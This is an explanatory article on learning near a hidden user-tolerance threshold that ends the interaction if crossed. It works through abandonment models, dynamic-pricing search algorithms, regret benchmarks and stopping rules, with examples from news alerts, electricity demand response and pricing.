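# Safe exploration near a hidden threshold: when to stop testing, and what learning costs

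## The problem: an unseen limit and a safe action

Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial when some trials can do lasting damage. In one version, the damage begins at a limit that the learner (the person, firm or program choosing the actions) cannot see. Acting closer to the limit brings a larger reward, but acting beyond it may end the interaction for good. The learner can only locate the limit by acting and observing the results, so it has to decide how long to keep testing, and it gives up some reward to run the tests.

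A news publisher, for example, sends alerts to a reader's phone. Each alert gives the reader a reason to open the app, so up to a point more alerts mean more visits. Past that point, the reader switches them off, quite possibly forever. The publisher doesn't know where that point is, and the reader may not either.

This is common. The Reuters Institute's *Walking the notification tightrope* (2025), which draws on a survey in eight countries, found that 79% of respondents got no news alerts in an average week, and that 43% of those people, or roughly a third of everyone surveyed, had disabled them. Some had received too many, but others found the alerts useless or the news upsetting. Publishers make very different guesses about how many alerts readers will tolerate. The Times of London sends at most four a day, because more can lead to a spike in people uninstalling the app. BBC News sends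 up to ten in the UK, while the Jerusalem Post and CNN Indonesia typically send up to fifty. Either audiences differ greatly in what they tolerate or some of these publishers have guessed badly, and it is hard to tell which from the outside.

### The model

Schmit and Johari (2018) built a small mathematical model of this kind of situation in *Learning with Abandonment*. In each round t, the learner picks an action x_t, any number from 0 to 1. For the publisher, let 0 stand for no alerts and 1 for fifty alerts a day, so the Times is at 0.08 and the BBC at 0.2.

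The user has a threshold θ on the same scale as the learner's action x_t. The learner cannot observe θ, which never changes in the basic model. If x_t is at or below θ, the user accepts the action and the learner earns a reward r(x_t), which increases with x_t. If x_t is above θ, which is called a crossing, the learner earns nothing in that round and the user leaves for good. This departure is called abandonment, and the learner earns no reward after it.

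Later rewards also count for less. The learner multiplies each round's reward by one more factor of γ, the discount factor, which lies between 0 and 1. Its total from one user is therefore

r(x₀) + γ r(x₁) + γ² r(x₂) + …

and the sum stops just before the first crossing. The learner wants the expected value of this total to be as large as possible.

The expectation is over users, because their thresholds differ. The threshold distribution F(x) is the share of users whose threshold is at most x, so a new user accepts a first action x with probability 1 − F(x). Raising x increases the reward if the user stays but lowers the chance that the user stays.

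### What each answer reveals

Every response tells the learner something about θ. An accepted action shows that the threshold is at least that high, and a refused one shows that it is lower. The range still open is the uncertainty interval [ℓ, u]. Rangi, Franceschetti and Tran-Thanh (2021), in *Sequential Choice Bandits with Feedback for Personalizing users' experience*, give an example in which a user accepts 0.3 and then refuses 0.6:

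```
                    0           0.3         0.6             1
start               [=======================================]
0.3 accepted                    [===========================]
0.6 refused                     [===========]
```

The lower end, ℓ = 0.3, is now the safe action, meaning the highest action the learner knows to be below the threshold. It is safe only because θ is fixed, so this user will accept again whatever they accepted before. Abstaining means taking the safe action and testing nothing riskier. The residual uncertainty is the width u − ℓ, which has shrunk here from 1 to 0.7 to 0.3. Before the first answer, the safe action is 0, which for the publisher means sending nothing, risking nothing and earning nothing.

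The interval also changes the chance that the next test succeeds. Given that θ lies between ℓ and u, the user accepts a new action y with probability (F(u) − F(y)) / (F(u) − F(ℓ)). If thresholds are spread evenly over the scale, a learner who knows that θ lies in [0.3, 0.6] has a 50% chance of success with 0.45 and a 90% chance with 0.33.

In the basic model, however, a refusal ends the interaction, so the interval [0.3, 0.6] in the last line of the diagram describes a user who has already left. While the user is still there, only ℓ can change, and u stays at its starting value. Learning an upper bound is useful with the same user only if users can refuse something without leaving.

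Two extensions allow a user to stay after a crossing. Schmit and Johari add a stay probability p, the chance that a user remains after a crossing; setting p = 0 gives the basic model. Rangi and colleagues instead give each user a patience budget B, the number of crossings that exhausts the user's patience. In both versions, a crossing earns nothing in the round where it happens, even if the user stays.

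### Other cases, and how well they fit

E-mail has the same structure as phone alerts. A newsletter writer gains from sending more, but each message risks an unsubscribe, after which the writer can't reach that reader. Users seem to react to more than volume. *Behavioural Effects of Agentic Messaging* (2025) describes an eight-week trial in a financial services app that compared rule-based messages with messages whose targets and pacing were chosen by a software agent. The agent's messages led to 21% fewer unsubscribes at a stable message frequency. With the rule-based messages, unsubscribes spiked whenever a campaign sent a burst. A model with one number per round can represent this if the number stands for something like intrusiveness rather than messages per day.

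Schmit and Johari's other main example is electricity. A utility that can turn down a household's air conditioning at peak hours saves more by cutting it further, until the household quits the scheme. Southern California Edison (SCE) has run such a scheme since the early 1980s. It gives customers bill credits for letting it switch off their air conditioners by radio for periods. Before 2012 the scheme had more than 325,000 residential customers. Between 2012 and 2020, over 89,000 left for reasons SCE classed as event-related, and SCE lost 80 megawatts of capacity as a result. In its 2021 testimony to the state regulator, SCE attributed the fall in participation to more frequent dispatches, longer hours and shrinking credits. It was arguing for limiting the scheme to emergencies, so it had some interest in blaming the events. Still, in its customer research that year, SCE described something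 very close to a threshold, with people taking part until the inconvenience exceeds the benefit.

Two details of the same case fit less well. Utility Dive, a trade publication, quoted an analyst who found that departures spiked even after SCE had reduced the hours. That shouldn't happen with a fixed threshold and immediate abandonment, because anyone who had tolerated the longer hours would tolerate the shorter ones. Tiredness that builds up would explain the spike better, and the falling credits might too. The analyst also found that customers who left in 2016 had been among the highest performers in 2015. The basic model gives every user the same reward function, so it would understate the loss from those departures.

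In a newer scheme in Sacramento, customers can refuse a temperature change without leaving the programme. *Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover*, a 2026 evaluation by Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty, describes the scheme, which has over 30,000 participants. The utility raises thermostat settings during at most fifteen events each summer, and customers can always override an event by turning the temperature back. An override reduces the utility's saving and is a sign that the utility has gone too far. The stay probability and the patience budget describe this situation.

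Rangi and colleagues also give examples from employment and negotiation. An employer pushes staff to work as hard as they will tolerate, and loses them after exceeding that limit too often. A negotiator who keeps asking for more than the other side would ever pay ends up with no deal.

### A running example

Schmit and Johari illustrate their results with a particularly simple choice of reward and thresholds, and it makes most quantities easy to work out by hand:

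- the reward equals the action, r(x) = x;
- thresholds are uniform on [0, 1], so F(x) = x and a new user accepts x with probability 1 − x;
- the discount factor is γ = 0.9.

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 in every round forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so a user who accepts 0.3 in every round is worth 3. The rounds are best thought of as fairly long. If each were a single day, a reward thirty days away would be worth only about 4% as much as one today, which is far too steep a discount for a publisher hoping to keep a reader for years.

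Suppose the learner takes the same action x with every user in every round. A share 1 − x of users accept it every time, so the expected total per user is 10 · x · (1 − x). Always taking 0.1 keeps nine users in ten and always taking 0.9 keeps one in ten, but both earn 0.9 per user. The best constant action is 0.5, which earns 2.5. It drives away half of all users in the first round, which is acceptable in this model because the users who remain more than make up for the ones who left.

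Nobody should read the uniform distribution as a claim about real audiences. It is there for the arithmetic.

### Regret, and compared with what

Regret is the expected reward that a learner loses compared with a stated benchmark policy. The number means little until one knows the benchmark. Take a learner that always plays 0.4 in the running example, and so earns 10 · 0.4 · 0.6 = 2.4 per user:

| Benchmark policy | What it does | Expected reward per user | Learner's regret per user |
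|---|---|---|---|
| Knows each user's threshold | Takes exactly θ every round | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Knows only the distribution F | Takes 0.5 every round | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Cautious | Takes 0.3 every round | 2.1 | −0.3 |

The same behaviour looks poor, nearly perfect or better than perfect, depending on the row.

No learner can match a benchmark that uses every user's threshold. Schmit and Johari prove that when each crossing ends the interaction, a learner who knows F but not θ can't beat the best constant action, here 0.5. Any learner therefore falls short of the benchmark by at least 2.5 per user, or 2,500 over a thousand users. This regret measures the value of information the learner could never have had, so experience with earlier users can't reduce it.

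Schmit and Johari therefore use the benchmark that knows only F. A learner can hope to match it because it can estimate F from successive users. If it succeeds, its regret per user shrinks towards zero as the number of users grows. When users give warnings before they leave, the best policy that knows F is no longer a constant action, so the benchmark must also adapt to each user's answers.

Rangi and colleagues measure regret against a cautious benchmark, the δ-policy, which takes the safe action once the uncertainty interval is no wider than a chosen δ and otherwise acts optimally. This δ-regret leaves out whatever the δ-policy itself loses by being cautious. That loss may be very small when δ is small. But a low δ-regret shows only that the learner did about as well as the δ-policy, so how well it did overall also depends on the size of that loss.

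The two papers also use different units. Schmit and Johari multiply each user's total by 1 − γ, which turns it into a kind of average per round, while Rangi and colleagues leave it as a sum. With γ = 0.9, the same shortfall is ten times larger in Rangi and colleagues' units.

### Stopping when nearly certain

Now suppose users do give warnings, so the learner can narrow the interval from both sides. Schmit and Johari find that the best policy begins with a search, somewhat like repeatedly halving the interval. At some point the learner stops testing and takes the safe action in every later round, even though the threshold's exact location is still unknown.

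Suppose the search has narrowed the interval to [0.50, 0.52]. The learner has located the threshold to within a fiftieth of the whole scale, and it settles on 0.50 for good. If this user's threshold is 0.52, the learner forgoes 0.02 in every later round. Yet at the start, when the threshold could have been anywhere from 0 to 1, the same learner was willing to take a substantial risk of crossing it.

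The learner in the threshold model takes risks while it knows little about the threshold and abstains once it knows nearly everything about it. Most safety rules do the opposite, requiring people to abstain when their uncertainty is large. A mushroom picker, for example, eats the species she knows and leaves the unfamiliar one in the ground.

The model allows the learner to cross the threshold, but crossing reduces its reward. Schmit and Johari contrast this with safe reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error under safety requirements. There the learner must avoid catastrophic states completely, and it usually starts with extra information, such as a region known to be safe. In the threshold model, the learner that settles on 0.50 is trying to get as much reward as it can. It stops testing because there is so little left to find out that another test would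 lower its expected reward.

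## How the cost of one crossing decides whether to search

How soon a learner should stop testing depends on how much it loses by crossing the threshold. In one model with a hidden threshold and yes-or-no answers, a crossing loses a single sale, and the learner does best to search until it knows the threshold almost exactly. In another such model, a crossing ends everything, and the learner does best not to search at all.

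### A crossing that costs one sale

Robert Kleinberg and Tom Leighton analysed the cheap kind of crossing in *The Value of Knowing a Demand Curve* (2003), which studies how a seller can learn what to charge. The seller has unlimited copies of a product, such as a song, and meets n buyers one after another. Each buyer wants at most one copy. The seller offers each buyer a price between 0 and 1, and the buyer accepts or refuses.

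In the simplest of the paper's three settings, all buyers value the song equally. That shared valuation is the threshold θ, the price is the action, and a price above θ is a crossing. If a buyer refuses, the seller earns nothing from that buyer, but the next buyer still arrives with the same θ, so the seller can use what each answer reveals to price for later buyers. Regret is the total revenue lost, without discounting, compared with a seller who knows θ and always charges it.

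Binary search, the obvious method, locates θ quickly but can be expensive. It tries the midpoint of the interval, keeps the half that must contain θ, and repeats. With a million buyers, 20 halvings shrink the interval below a millionth. The seller then charges the lower end, which is the safe action, and loses less than a millionth per buyer. But if θ is exactly 0.5, the first buyer accepts 0.5 and the next 19 refuse 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on. Each refusal costs the seller 0.5, for a total of 9.5.

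Binary search treats guesses that are too high and too low alike, but in pricing their losses are very different. A price 0.01 too low loses 0.01, while a price 0.01 too high loses the whole sale. In *Contextual Search via Intrinsic Volumes*, Paes Leme and Schneider (2018) compare pricing with a problem in which the learner loses only the distance between its guess and θ, in either direction. Binary search keeps the total loss in that problem below a constant, however many rounds there are, because the loss in each round can't exceed the width of the interval, which halves every time.

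Some markets behave like that too. *Dynamic Pricing in Two-Sided Markets* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) considers a platform that proposes one price to a seller and a buyer and wants them to trade. If the buyer values the good only slightly more than it costs the seller, a workable price is hard to find, but a missed trade loses very little. Halving therefore costs the platform at most 1 in total, for any number of rounds. If several buyers compete for the seller's one unit, the platform wants the one who values it most, so it must raise the price and risk every buyer refusing. The regret then grows with the number of rounds again.

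### Small steps up, then much smaller ones

Kleinberg and Leighton's algorithm uses few refusals. The seller starts at the bottom of the interval and raises the price in equal steps until a buyer refuses. After each refusal, the seller returns to the last accepted price and climbs again with the step size squared, so the steps shrink from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16, 1/256, 1/65,536 and so on. Once the interval is shorter than 1/n, the seller charges every remaining buyer the price at its lower end.

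Restatements of the algorithm differ in one detail. In the account by Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, a phase ends only with a refusal. Paes Leme and Schneider instead calculate the step from the current width of the interval, so the seller also moves on when acceptances alone have narrowed the interval to a single step. This avoids offering a price that an earlier buyer has already refused. (Their formula has no value while the width is still 1, so the first step of 1/2 has to come from elsewhere.) With this second version, a million buyers and θ = 0.4, the search goes like this:

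| Step | Prices accepted | Lost on acceptances | Prices refused | Lost on refusals | Interval afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | [0, 0.5] |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | [0.25, 0.5] |
| 1/16 | 2 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.4 | [0.375, 0.4375] |
| 1/256 | 6 | 0.07 | 1 | 0.4 | [0.3984, 0.4023] |
| 1/65,536 | 102 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.4 | width 1/65,536 |
| 1/2³² | 26,214 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.4 | width 1/2³² |

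The total loss is about 2.5, out of the 400,000 that a seller who knew θ would have earned. Binary search would lose about 4.6 here. At θ = 0.5, binary search loses 9.5 and the small-step search loses 2.5. Both methods lose so little that a real shop might not care which one it uses, but their losses grow differently.

To see how, take any phase after the first and write ε for its step. Because the seller obtained ε by squaring, the interval is at most √ε wide when the phase begins. Each acceptance moves the lower end up by ε, so there is room for at most √ε/ε = 1/√ε acceptances. Each of them loses at most √ε, since both the price and θ lie inside the interval. Multiplied together, these give at most 1. The phase contains at most one refusal, which also loses at most 1. So a phase costs at most 2, whether it lasts for two buyers or for twenty thousand. (The first phase, with its single step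 of 1/2, costs no more than that either.)

The step after j squarings is 2 to the power −2ʲ. It falls below 1/n once 2ʲ exceeds log₂ n, that is, once j exceeds log₂ log₂ n. For a million buyers, log₂ n is about 20 and log₂ log₂ n is about 4.3, so there are six phases, counting the first. The final stretch at the lower end adds at most 1/n per buyer, or at most 1 in total. The regret therefore grows no faster than log log n, compared with log n for binary search. If the number of buyers rises from a million to a trillion, binary search needs twice as many halvings, while the small-step search needs one more phase.

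The same calculation shows why the step should be the square of the interval's width. Climbing through an interval of width Δ in steps of ε can cost the seller up to Δ²/ε in acceptances, and setting ε = Δ² keeps that limit at 1. Much smaller steps would raise that cost, while larger ones would narrow the interval less with each refusal, so the seller would have to pay for more refusals.

Kleinberg and Leighton also proved that no algorithm can beat log log n by more than a constant factor. *Toward Optimal Regret in Robust Pricing* (Kalupahana, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) still gives this as the optimal rate for a single fixed valuation.

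Even this seller, who loses little from a refusal, stops before it knows θ exactly. Once the interval containing θ is shorter than 1/n, knowing θ exactly would add less than 1/n in revenue per buyer, or less than 1 over all n buyers, while another refusal would cost θ. A seller that expects more buyers searches longer because 1/n is smaller.

### What the cheap search relies on

The search works only if every answer is correct. Suppose that in the table's third phase a buyer with θ = 0.4 refuses 0.3125 by mistake. The seller then believes that θ lies between 0.25 and 0.3125. It raises its price towards 0.3125 but never above it, and so loses almost 0.09 on every later sale, or more than 80,000 over the million buyers.

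Kalupahana and colleagues allow up to C false answers. Gupta and colleagues had already shown that regret of order C + log log n is then impossible. Kalupahana and colleagues return to binary search and add checks. Before trying a midpoint, the seller again offers the prices at both ends of the current interval. If a buyer refuses the lower price or accepts the upper one, some answer must have been false, and the seller returns to the previous, wider interval. The regret is of order C + log n if the seller knows C, and C + (log n)² if not. When the interval is correct, offering the upper price deliberately crosses the threshold. Each crossing loses the seller only one sale, but a learner whose user might leave for good could hardly use this check.

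Mohri and Muñoz Medina study buyers who give false answers on purpose. Kleinberg and Leighton's buyers have no reason to do this, because the seller meets a new one each time. But a buyer who comes back every day gains by refusing a price they would gladly pay, if the refusal lowers later prices. Against binary search, one false refusal at the start can keep every later price below half of what the good is worth to the buyer. Mohri and Muñoz Medina therefore have the seller repeat a refused price for several rounds before lowering it, so that a buyer who bluffs misses several purchases. This works on buyers who care less about later rounds than about the present one. In the basic threshold model, users can't bluff this way, because refusing means leaving.

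Buyers who respond honestly but have different valuations are harder still, and Kleinberg and Leighton's bounds for them grow at least as fast as √n in the worst case. Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and Perchet (2019), in *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations*, study an intermediate case, where buyers fall into a few groups that each share one valuation. They adapt the small-step search, but the seller must offer a price many times to estimate what share of buyers accepts it. If the seller knows a minimum size for the groups, locating each group's valuation costs on the order of log n · log log n.

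### When the first crossing is final

In Schmit and Johari's basic model, each user has their own threshold, so after a refusal there is no identical buyer to try next.

Schmit and Johari's Proposition 1 shows that if r(x)(1 − F(x)) has a single highest point x*, the best policy plays x* in every round. It doesn't start low and raise the action a little at a time for as long as the user stays, though that would seem sensible and Schmit and Johari say they might have expected it. Finding x* requires the reward function r and the threshold distribution F, but not the discount factor γ.

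In the running example, x* is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, so the total for x* is 0.25/(1 − γ) = 2.5. Schmit and Johari's appendix has γ in the denominator instead of 1 − γ, which would give 0.28. That must be a slip, because the series in their proof, 1 + γ + γ² + …, adds up to 1/(1 − γ).

The main text of their paper sketches the reason briefly, and the argument here fills in the steps. Suppose the best policy played some action y in one round and a higher action z in the next. We can compare it with a policy that skips y and plays z and all later actions one round earlier.

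- Users with a threshold below y leave in the same round under both policies, and earn the learner nothing in that round.
- For users who would accept y, write V(y) for the total the learner can expect once it knows that they accept y. The original policy collects r(y) and then gets V(y) one round late, for a total of r(y) + γV(y). The policy that skips y gets V(y) straight away.

Skipping is at least as good if V(y) ≥ r(y) + γV(y), or equivalently V(y) ≥ r(y)/(1 − γ). This always holds, because the learner can earn r(y)/(1 − γ) by repeating y forever. So an increase that is worth making in the next round is worth making now. Lowering the action doesn't help either, because a lower action earns less and is no safer than one the user has already accepted.

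Among users who accept 0.3, a learner that plays 0.3 once and then 0.5 forever earns 0.3 + 0.9 × 3.57 = 3.51 on average. Going straight to 0.5 with the same users would have earned it 3.57.

### The same result by value iteration

Schmit and Johari's full proof uses value iteration, which works out what a problem is worth with one round left, then with two, then with three, until the numbers settle. While the user is still there, all the learner knows is the safe action ℓ. Write S(x) for 1 − F(x), the share of users who accept x. The value of continuing from ℓ satisfies

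V(ℓ) = max over y ≥ ℓ of [S(y)/S(ℓ)] · [r(y) + γV(y)].

The first bracket is the chance that a user who accepts ℓ also accepts y. The second is what the learner gets if they do. Multiplying both sides by S(ℓ), and writing J(ℓ) for S(ℓ)V(ℓ), removes the fraction:

J(ℓ) = max over y ≥ ℓ of [r(y)S(y) + γJ(y)].

With one round left, J(ℓ) is the largest available r(y)S(y). The learner gets it by playing x*, provided that ℓ is not already above x*. With two rounds left, the learner wants a high r(y)S(y) now and a high J(y) afterwards. Playing y = x* maximizes both, so the learner doesn't have to give up some reward now for a better position later, as it would in many problems of this kind. The same holds with three or more rounds left. In the running example, the values starting from ℓ = 0 are 0.25, 0.475 and 0.678 with one, two and three rounds left, and they approach 2.5 as the number of rounds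 grows.

The equation for J also makes it easy to evaluate any rising plan x₀ ≤ x₁ ≤ x₂ …. A user is still there and accepts xₜ exactly when θ is at least xₜ, whatever lower actions came before. The plan's expected total is therefore the sum of γᵗ r(xₜ)S(xₜ) over all rounds, and each term is largest when xₜ = x*.

| Plan in the running example | Expected total per user |
|---|---|
| 0.5 in every round | 2.50 |
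| 0.3 once, then 0.5 | 2.46 |
| 0.5 once, then 0.6 | 2.41 |
| From 0.05 up by 0.05 a round, then 0.5 from the tenth round | 1.91 |

The cautious climb in the last row is the worst of the four, almost a quarter below the best. A user with a threshold of 0.45 leaves at 0.5 whether the learner works up to it or starts there. Working up to it collects some small rewards from this user first, but while climbing it also collects only those small rewards from the half of all users who would have accepted 0.5 from the start.

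Moving up from 0.5 fails for a different reason. Users who have accepted 0.5 have thresholds spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Their average threshold is 0.75, well above 0.6, but a move to 0.6 still loses a fifth of them. The remaining four fifths bring in 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 per round for each user who was there before the move, slightly less than the 0.5 the learner already had.

The best action is the same in every round, so it doesn't depend on how heavily the learner weighs one round against another. A publisher that cares only about today and one that plans for decades should both choose 0.5. For any γ, the learner earns half of what it would if it knew each user's threshold. By contrast, Kleinberg and Leighton's seller, which also starts without knowing θ, loses less than a thousandth of one per cent in the table above.

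The result also means that the learner treats every user the same. In the publisher example, every reader gets 25 alerts a day, even one who would have accepted 45. If users sometimes stay after a crossing, the learner can tailor its choices to each user because it can act on a refusal.

### A threshold that changes every round

So far, we have assumed that a user who accepts an action once will always accept it. Schmit and Johari also solve the opposite case, in which each user's threshold is drawn anew from F in every round. A user who tolerates ten alerts on Monday may then leave over five on Tuesday. Some of Southern California Edison's customers behaved a little like this, leaving after the utility had already cut back the hours.

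Under Proposition 2 the best policy is again constant, though for a simpler reason. An acceptance reveals nothing about the next round, so a user who is still there presents exactly the same problem as before, and whatever was best then is best now. With a constant action x, the value satisfies V = S(x)(r(x) + γV). Solving for V gives

V = r(x)S(x) / (1 − γS(x)),

and the learner picks the x that makes this largest.

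In the running example this is x(1 − x)/(0.1 + 0.9x). Its maximum is about 0.58, at about x = 0.24, compared with 2.5 at x = 0.5 when the threshold is fixed. If the learner kept playing 0.5, it would earn only 0.45.

The action is lower because the losses repeat. With a fixed threshold, playing 0.5 loses users only in the first round. With a fresh threshold each round, it loses half the remaining users every time, and the average user accepts once before leaving. Playing 0.24 gives up some reward per round to keep users longer, and the average user accepts about three times. Only about 6% are left after ten rounds.

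How much it should give up depends on the discount factor γ, which had no effect before. In this example, the best action is s/(1 + s), where s = √(1 − γ), and its value is 1/(1 + s)².

| Discount factor γ | Best action, redrawn threshold | Value, redrawn threshold | Value of 0.5, fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 2.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 25 |

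A more patient learner becomes steadily more careful but gains little from it, since the value never exceeds 1, however close γ comes to 1. Every action above zero carries some risk in every round, so everyone eventually leaves. With fixed thresholds, by contrast, the half who stay keep generating reward indefinitely.

### Thresholds with some noise

Real users presumably lie somewhere between these two cases, with a stable tolerance and some good and bad days. Schmit and Johari model this as a threshold θ + εₜ, where θ stays fixed and the noise εₜ is drawn independently each round. The best policy then generally rises over time instead of staying constant. It is intractable because what the learner should believe about θ depends on every action it has taken. The rise makes sense because repeating an action now gives the learner information, which it did not when the threshold was fixed or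 completely new each round. If the noise is substantial, one acceptance may just reflect a good day, but a user who has accepted 0.4 twenty times probably has a high θ.

Two further results limit how much a learner loses by staying with a constant action anyway. Proposition 3 covers small noise, where εₜ always lies between −y and y. It also assumes that the reward function r is Lipschitz, meaning that r changes by at most L times the change in the action. Some constant action then comes within 2yL/(1 − γ) of the best policy.

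The proof compares the least favourable noise with the most favourable. If the learner plays x* − y, everyone with θ of at least x* accepts in every round, whatever the noise. This loses at most yL per round compared with the noise-free model. If the noise were always at its most favourable, every threshold would be higher by y, and the best policy would gain at most yL per round. The true optimum can't be better than that. The comparison doesn't assume that the noise is independent from round to round, so the bound would also hold for a reader whose tolerance dips for a week, as long as it never moves by more than y.

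With noise of up to 0.01 in the running example, the bound is 2 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.2, or 8% of the 2.5 that the noise-free policy earns. The actual loss is at most 0.1, because playing 0.49 earns at least 2.45 and raising every threshold by 0.01 would allow at most 2.55. But the bound grows quickly with the noise, and at y = 0.125 it guarantees nothing because it equals the full 2.5.

Proposition 4 covers the case where the noise is large compared with the differences between users. It compares a constant action with an oracle that knows θ for each user but can't foresee the noise. Suppose that all but a share η of users have θ within an interval of width w. (The paper's formal definition prints η where it needs 1 − η, as its own explanation in words makes clear.) Suppose also that rewards never exceed B, that the available actions form a continuous range, and that acting on a slightly wrong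 θ is only slightly costly. More exactly, if the learner plays the best action for one value of θ instead of another, the resulting value changes by at most L_v times the distance between the two. The loss is then at most

L_v · w/2 + 2ηB/(1 − γ).

Here a constant action does well because users resemble one another, each answer is mostly noise, and few users stay long enough for the learner to benefit from what it learns.

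The proposition as printed has the learner play the midpoint of the interval, but the proof establishes the bound only for the action that would be best if θ were at the midpoint. In the running example with the redrawn threshold, a uniform draw from 0 to 1 is the same as setting θ = 0.5 for every user and adding noise of up to 0.5 either way. Since all users have the same θ, w can be arbitrarily small and η can be zero, so the bound on the loss is practically zero. The best action against θ = 0.5 is 0.24, which earns the full 0.58, while playing the midpoint, 0.5, earns 0.45.

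The second term of the bound can also be large. With γ = 0.9 and B = 1 it equals 20η, so it exceeds 0.58 if just 3% of users fall outside the interval. A wider interval leaves fewer users outside but raises the first term. Medium-sized noise can be too large for the first proposition to apply and too small for the second. Schmit and Johari don't work out how much a rising policy would gain in that case.

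## When users give warnings: searching first, then settling for the safe action

In the basic model, users refuse by leaving, but many real users object before they leave. A reader who dislikes an alert can switch alerts off, but will more often ignore it. Schmit and Johari suggest treating an ignored alert as a sign of dissatisfaction.

### A user who may stay

In Schmit and Johari's extension, the learner sees after every action whether it crossed the threshold, and a user stays after each crossing with the same probability p. Someone who has stayed through nine crossings is as likely to stay after the tenth as after the first. With p = 1, nobody leaves, and the learner loses only one round's reward per crossing.

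In one passage, Schmit and Johari call p the probability of abandonment, although they define it in the model as the probability of staying. The error changes no numbers because the passage describes a policy computed for p = 0.5, where the two probabilities are equal. It remains in the published version, which uses q instead of p.

The learner only has to remember the uncertainty interval. Let V(ℓ, u) be the most it can expect to earn from a user whose threshold lies between ℓ and u, and let a(y) be the chance that this user accepts y, which is (F(u) − F(y)) / (F(u) − F(ℓ)) as before. Then

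V(ℓ, u) = max over y from ℓ to u of { a(y) · [r(y) + γV(y, u)] + (1 − a(y)) · pγV(ℓ, y) }.

This is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation by the values of the situations that can follow it. The first term covers acceptance, where the learner earns r(y) now and continues from the interval [y, u] one round later, discounted by γ. The second term covers refusal, where the learner earns nothing now, keeps the user with probability p, and continues from [ℓ, y]. Choosing the safe action, y = ℓ, leaves the interval unchanged.

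The equation printed in Schmit and Johari's appendix lacks the factor p, so it would describe users who never leave. This looks like another slip, because a later line of the appendix includes the factor as β.

### A user with a limited budget of patience

Schmit and Johari suggested a patience budget as one of several extensions, and Rangi and colleagues studied it. In this version, the learner also has to track how much patience the user has left.

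Their counting needs some care. In words, a user leaves when the budget is used up, so a budget of 1 should mean leaving at the first crossing. But Rangi and colleagues also describe users who leave at the first crossing as having B = 0, and their proofs set a user's value to zero only when the remaining budget drops below zero. In their equation, then, the budget counts the crossings that a user will still forgive. Calling that number b, to keep it apart from B, the equation is

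V(ℓ, u, b) = max over y from ℓ to u of { a(y) · [r(y) + γV(y, u, b)] + (1 − a(y)) · γV(ℓ, y, b − 1) },

with V = 0 once b reaches −1. Acceptance leaves b unchanged and refusal lowers it by one. There is no p, because staying is certain while b is at least 1, and leaving is certain at the next crossing when b = 0.

This equation is for hard feedback, where the learner gets an answer after every action. With soft feedback, the learner gets an answer with probability p₁ after an accepted action and p₂ after a crossing. If no answer comes, Rangi and colleagues' equation leaves the interval unchanged but still lowers the budget if there was a crossing. This isn't quite consistent with their assumption of an oracle that knows F and the remaining patience. When that oracle sees the patience fall, it learns that the action was too high, even without an answer. They also point out that if p₁ = 1,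 silence can only mean a crossing, yet their equation leaves u unchanged even then. So the policy it describes is the best one only for a learner that infers nothing from silence or from a falling budget.

Neither Bellman equation has a general closed-form solution, but we can still say quite a lot about what the best policy does.

### Partial learning

Schmit and Johari's main result here, Proposition 9, concerns the stay-probability model. For any upper end u inside the range of possible actions, there is a width ε(u) > 0 such that once the interval is narrower than ε(u), the best action is ℓ in every later round. We call this settling. The user is then worth exactly r(ℓ)/(1 − γ). Schmit and Johari call the result partial learning, because the learner never finds out exactly where the threshold is. It holds even for p = 1, when the learner could keep testing forever without losing anyone.

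The proposition needs conditions on both the reward and the thresholds. The reward function must be increasing, bounded and Lipschitz, and it must not be zero inside the range of actions. The main condition on thresholds is that risk becomes concentrated as the interval narrows, meaning that for any number λ, however large, there must be an interval width below which a step of size y above ℓ has a refusal chance of more than λy. The thresholds must also meet a smoothness condition, which is that if ℓ rises by ε while u stays fixed, the chance that a user accepts a step of a given size can rise by at most a constant times ε.

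A uniformly distributed threshold satisfies both conditions. If w is the width u − ℓ, the chance that a step of size y is refused is y/w, and 1/w grows without limit as w shrinks. Raising ℓ only makes a given step riskier, so the smoothness condition holds too.

A gap in the distribution of thresholds violates the first condition. If no user has a threshold between 0.50 and 0.51, a learner that has narrowed the interval to [0.50, 0.52] should move to 0.51, because the move carries no risk.

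The proof compares two quantities that both shrink with the size of the step. Acceptance of a step y can improve the learner's position by at most some constant L times y, because the conditions make the value function Lipschitz as well. Refusal has a chance of more than λy and costs at least the r(ℓ) that the learner would have earned that round. Dividing both by y leaves L on one side and λr(ℓ) on the other. L is fixed, while λ grows as the interval narrows, so at some width every step loses more than it gains. (The derivative printed near the end of the proof has a small error, but its sign is right and the conclusion stands.)

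Proposition 9 also states that ε(u) never falls as u rises. The learner therefore searches longer with users whose threshold is known to be low, because it has less to lose with them, and settles sooner with users who might have high thresholds.

### An exact stopping rule for the running example

The proposition shows that a stopping width exists but doesn't give its size. For the running example, with r(x) = x and uniform thresholds, a short calculation, which is in neither paper, gives the exact width.

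Compare settling at ℓ now with testing ℓ + y once and settling afterwards, whatever the user does.

- Settling now is worth ℓ/(1 − γ).
- With probability (w − y)/w the user accepts the test, and the learner earns (ℓ + y)/(1 − γ).
- With probability y/w the user refuses. The learner earns nothing this round, and with probability p it earns ℓ in every later round, which is worth pγℓ/(1 − γ) on average.

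Subtracting the value of settling from the expected value of testing gives the change due to the test:

(y/w) · (w − y − ℓ(1 − pγ)) / (1 − γ).

If w is greater than (1 − pγ)ℓ, this is positive for a small enough y, so the learner should not settle yet. If w is at most (1 − pγ)ℓ, it is negative for every y. The learner therefore settles exactly when

w ≤ (1 − pγ)ℓ.

On the interval [0.5, 0.6] with γ = 0.9, settling is worth 5. If users never leave, settling is better only when the interval is narrower than 0.05. This one is 0.1 wide, and a test of 0.525 gains an average of 0.06 over settling. If half of all refusals make the user leave for good, settling is better at any width below 0.275, and the same test loses an average of 0.50.

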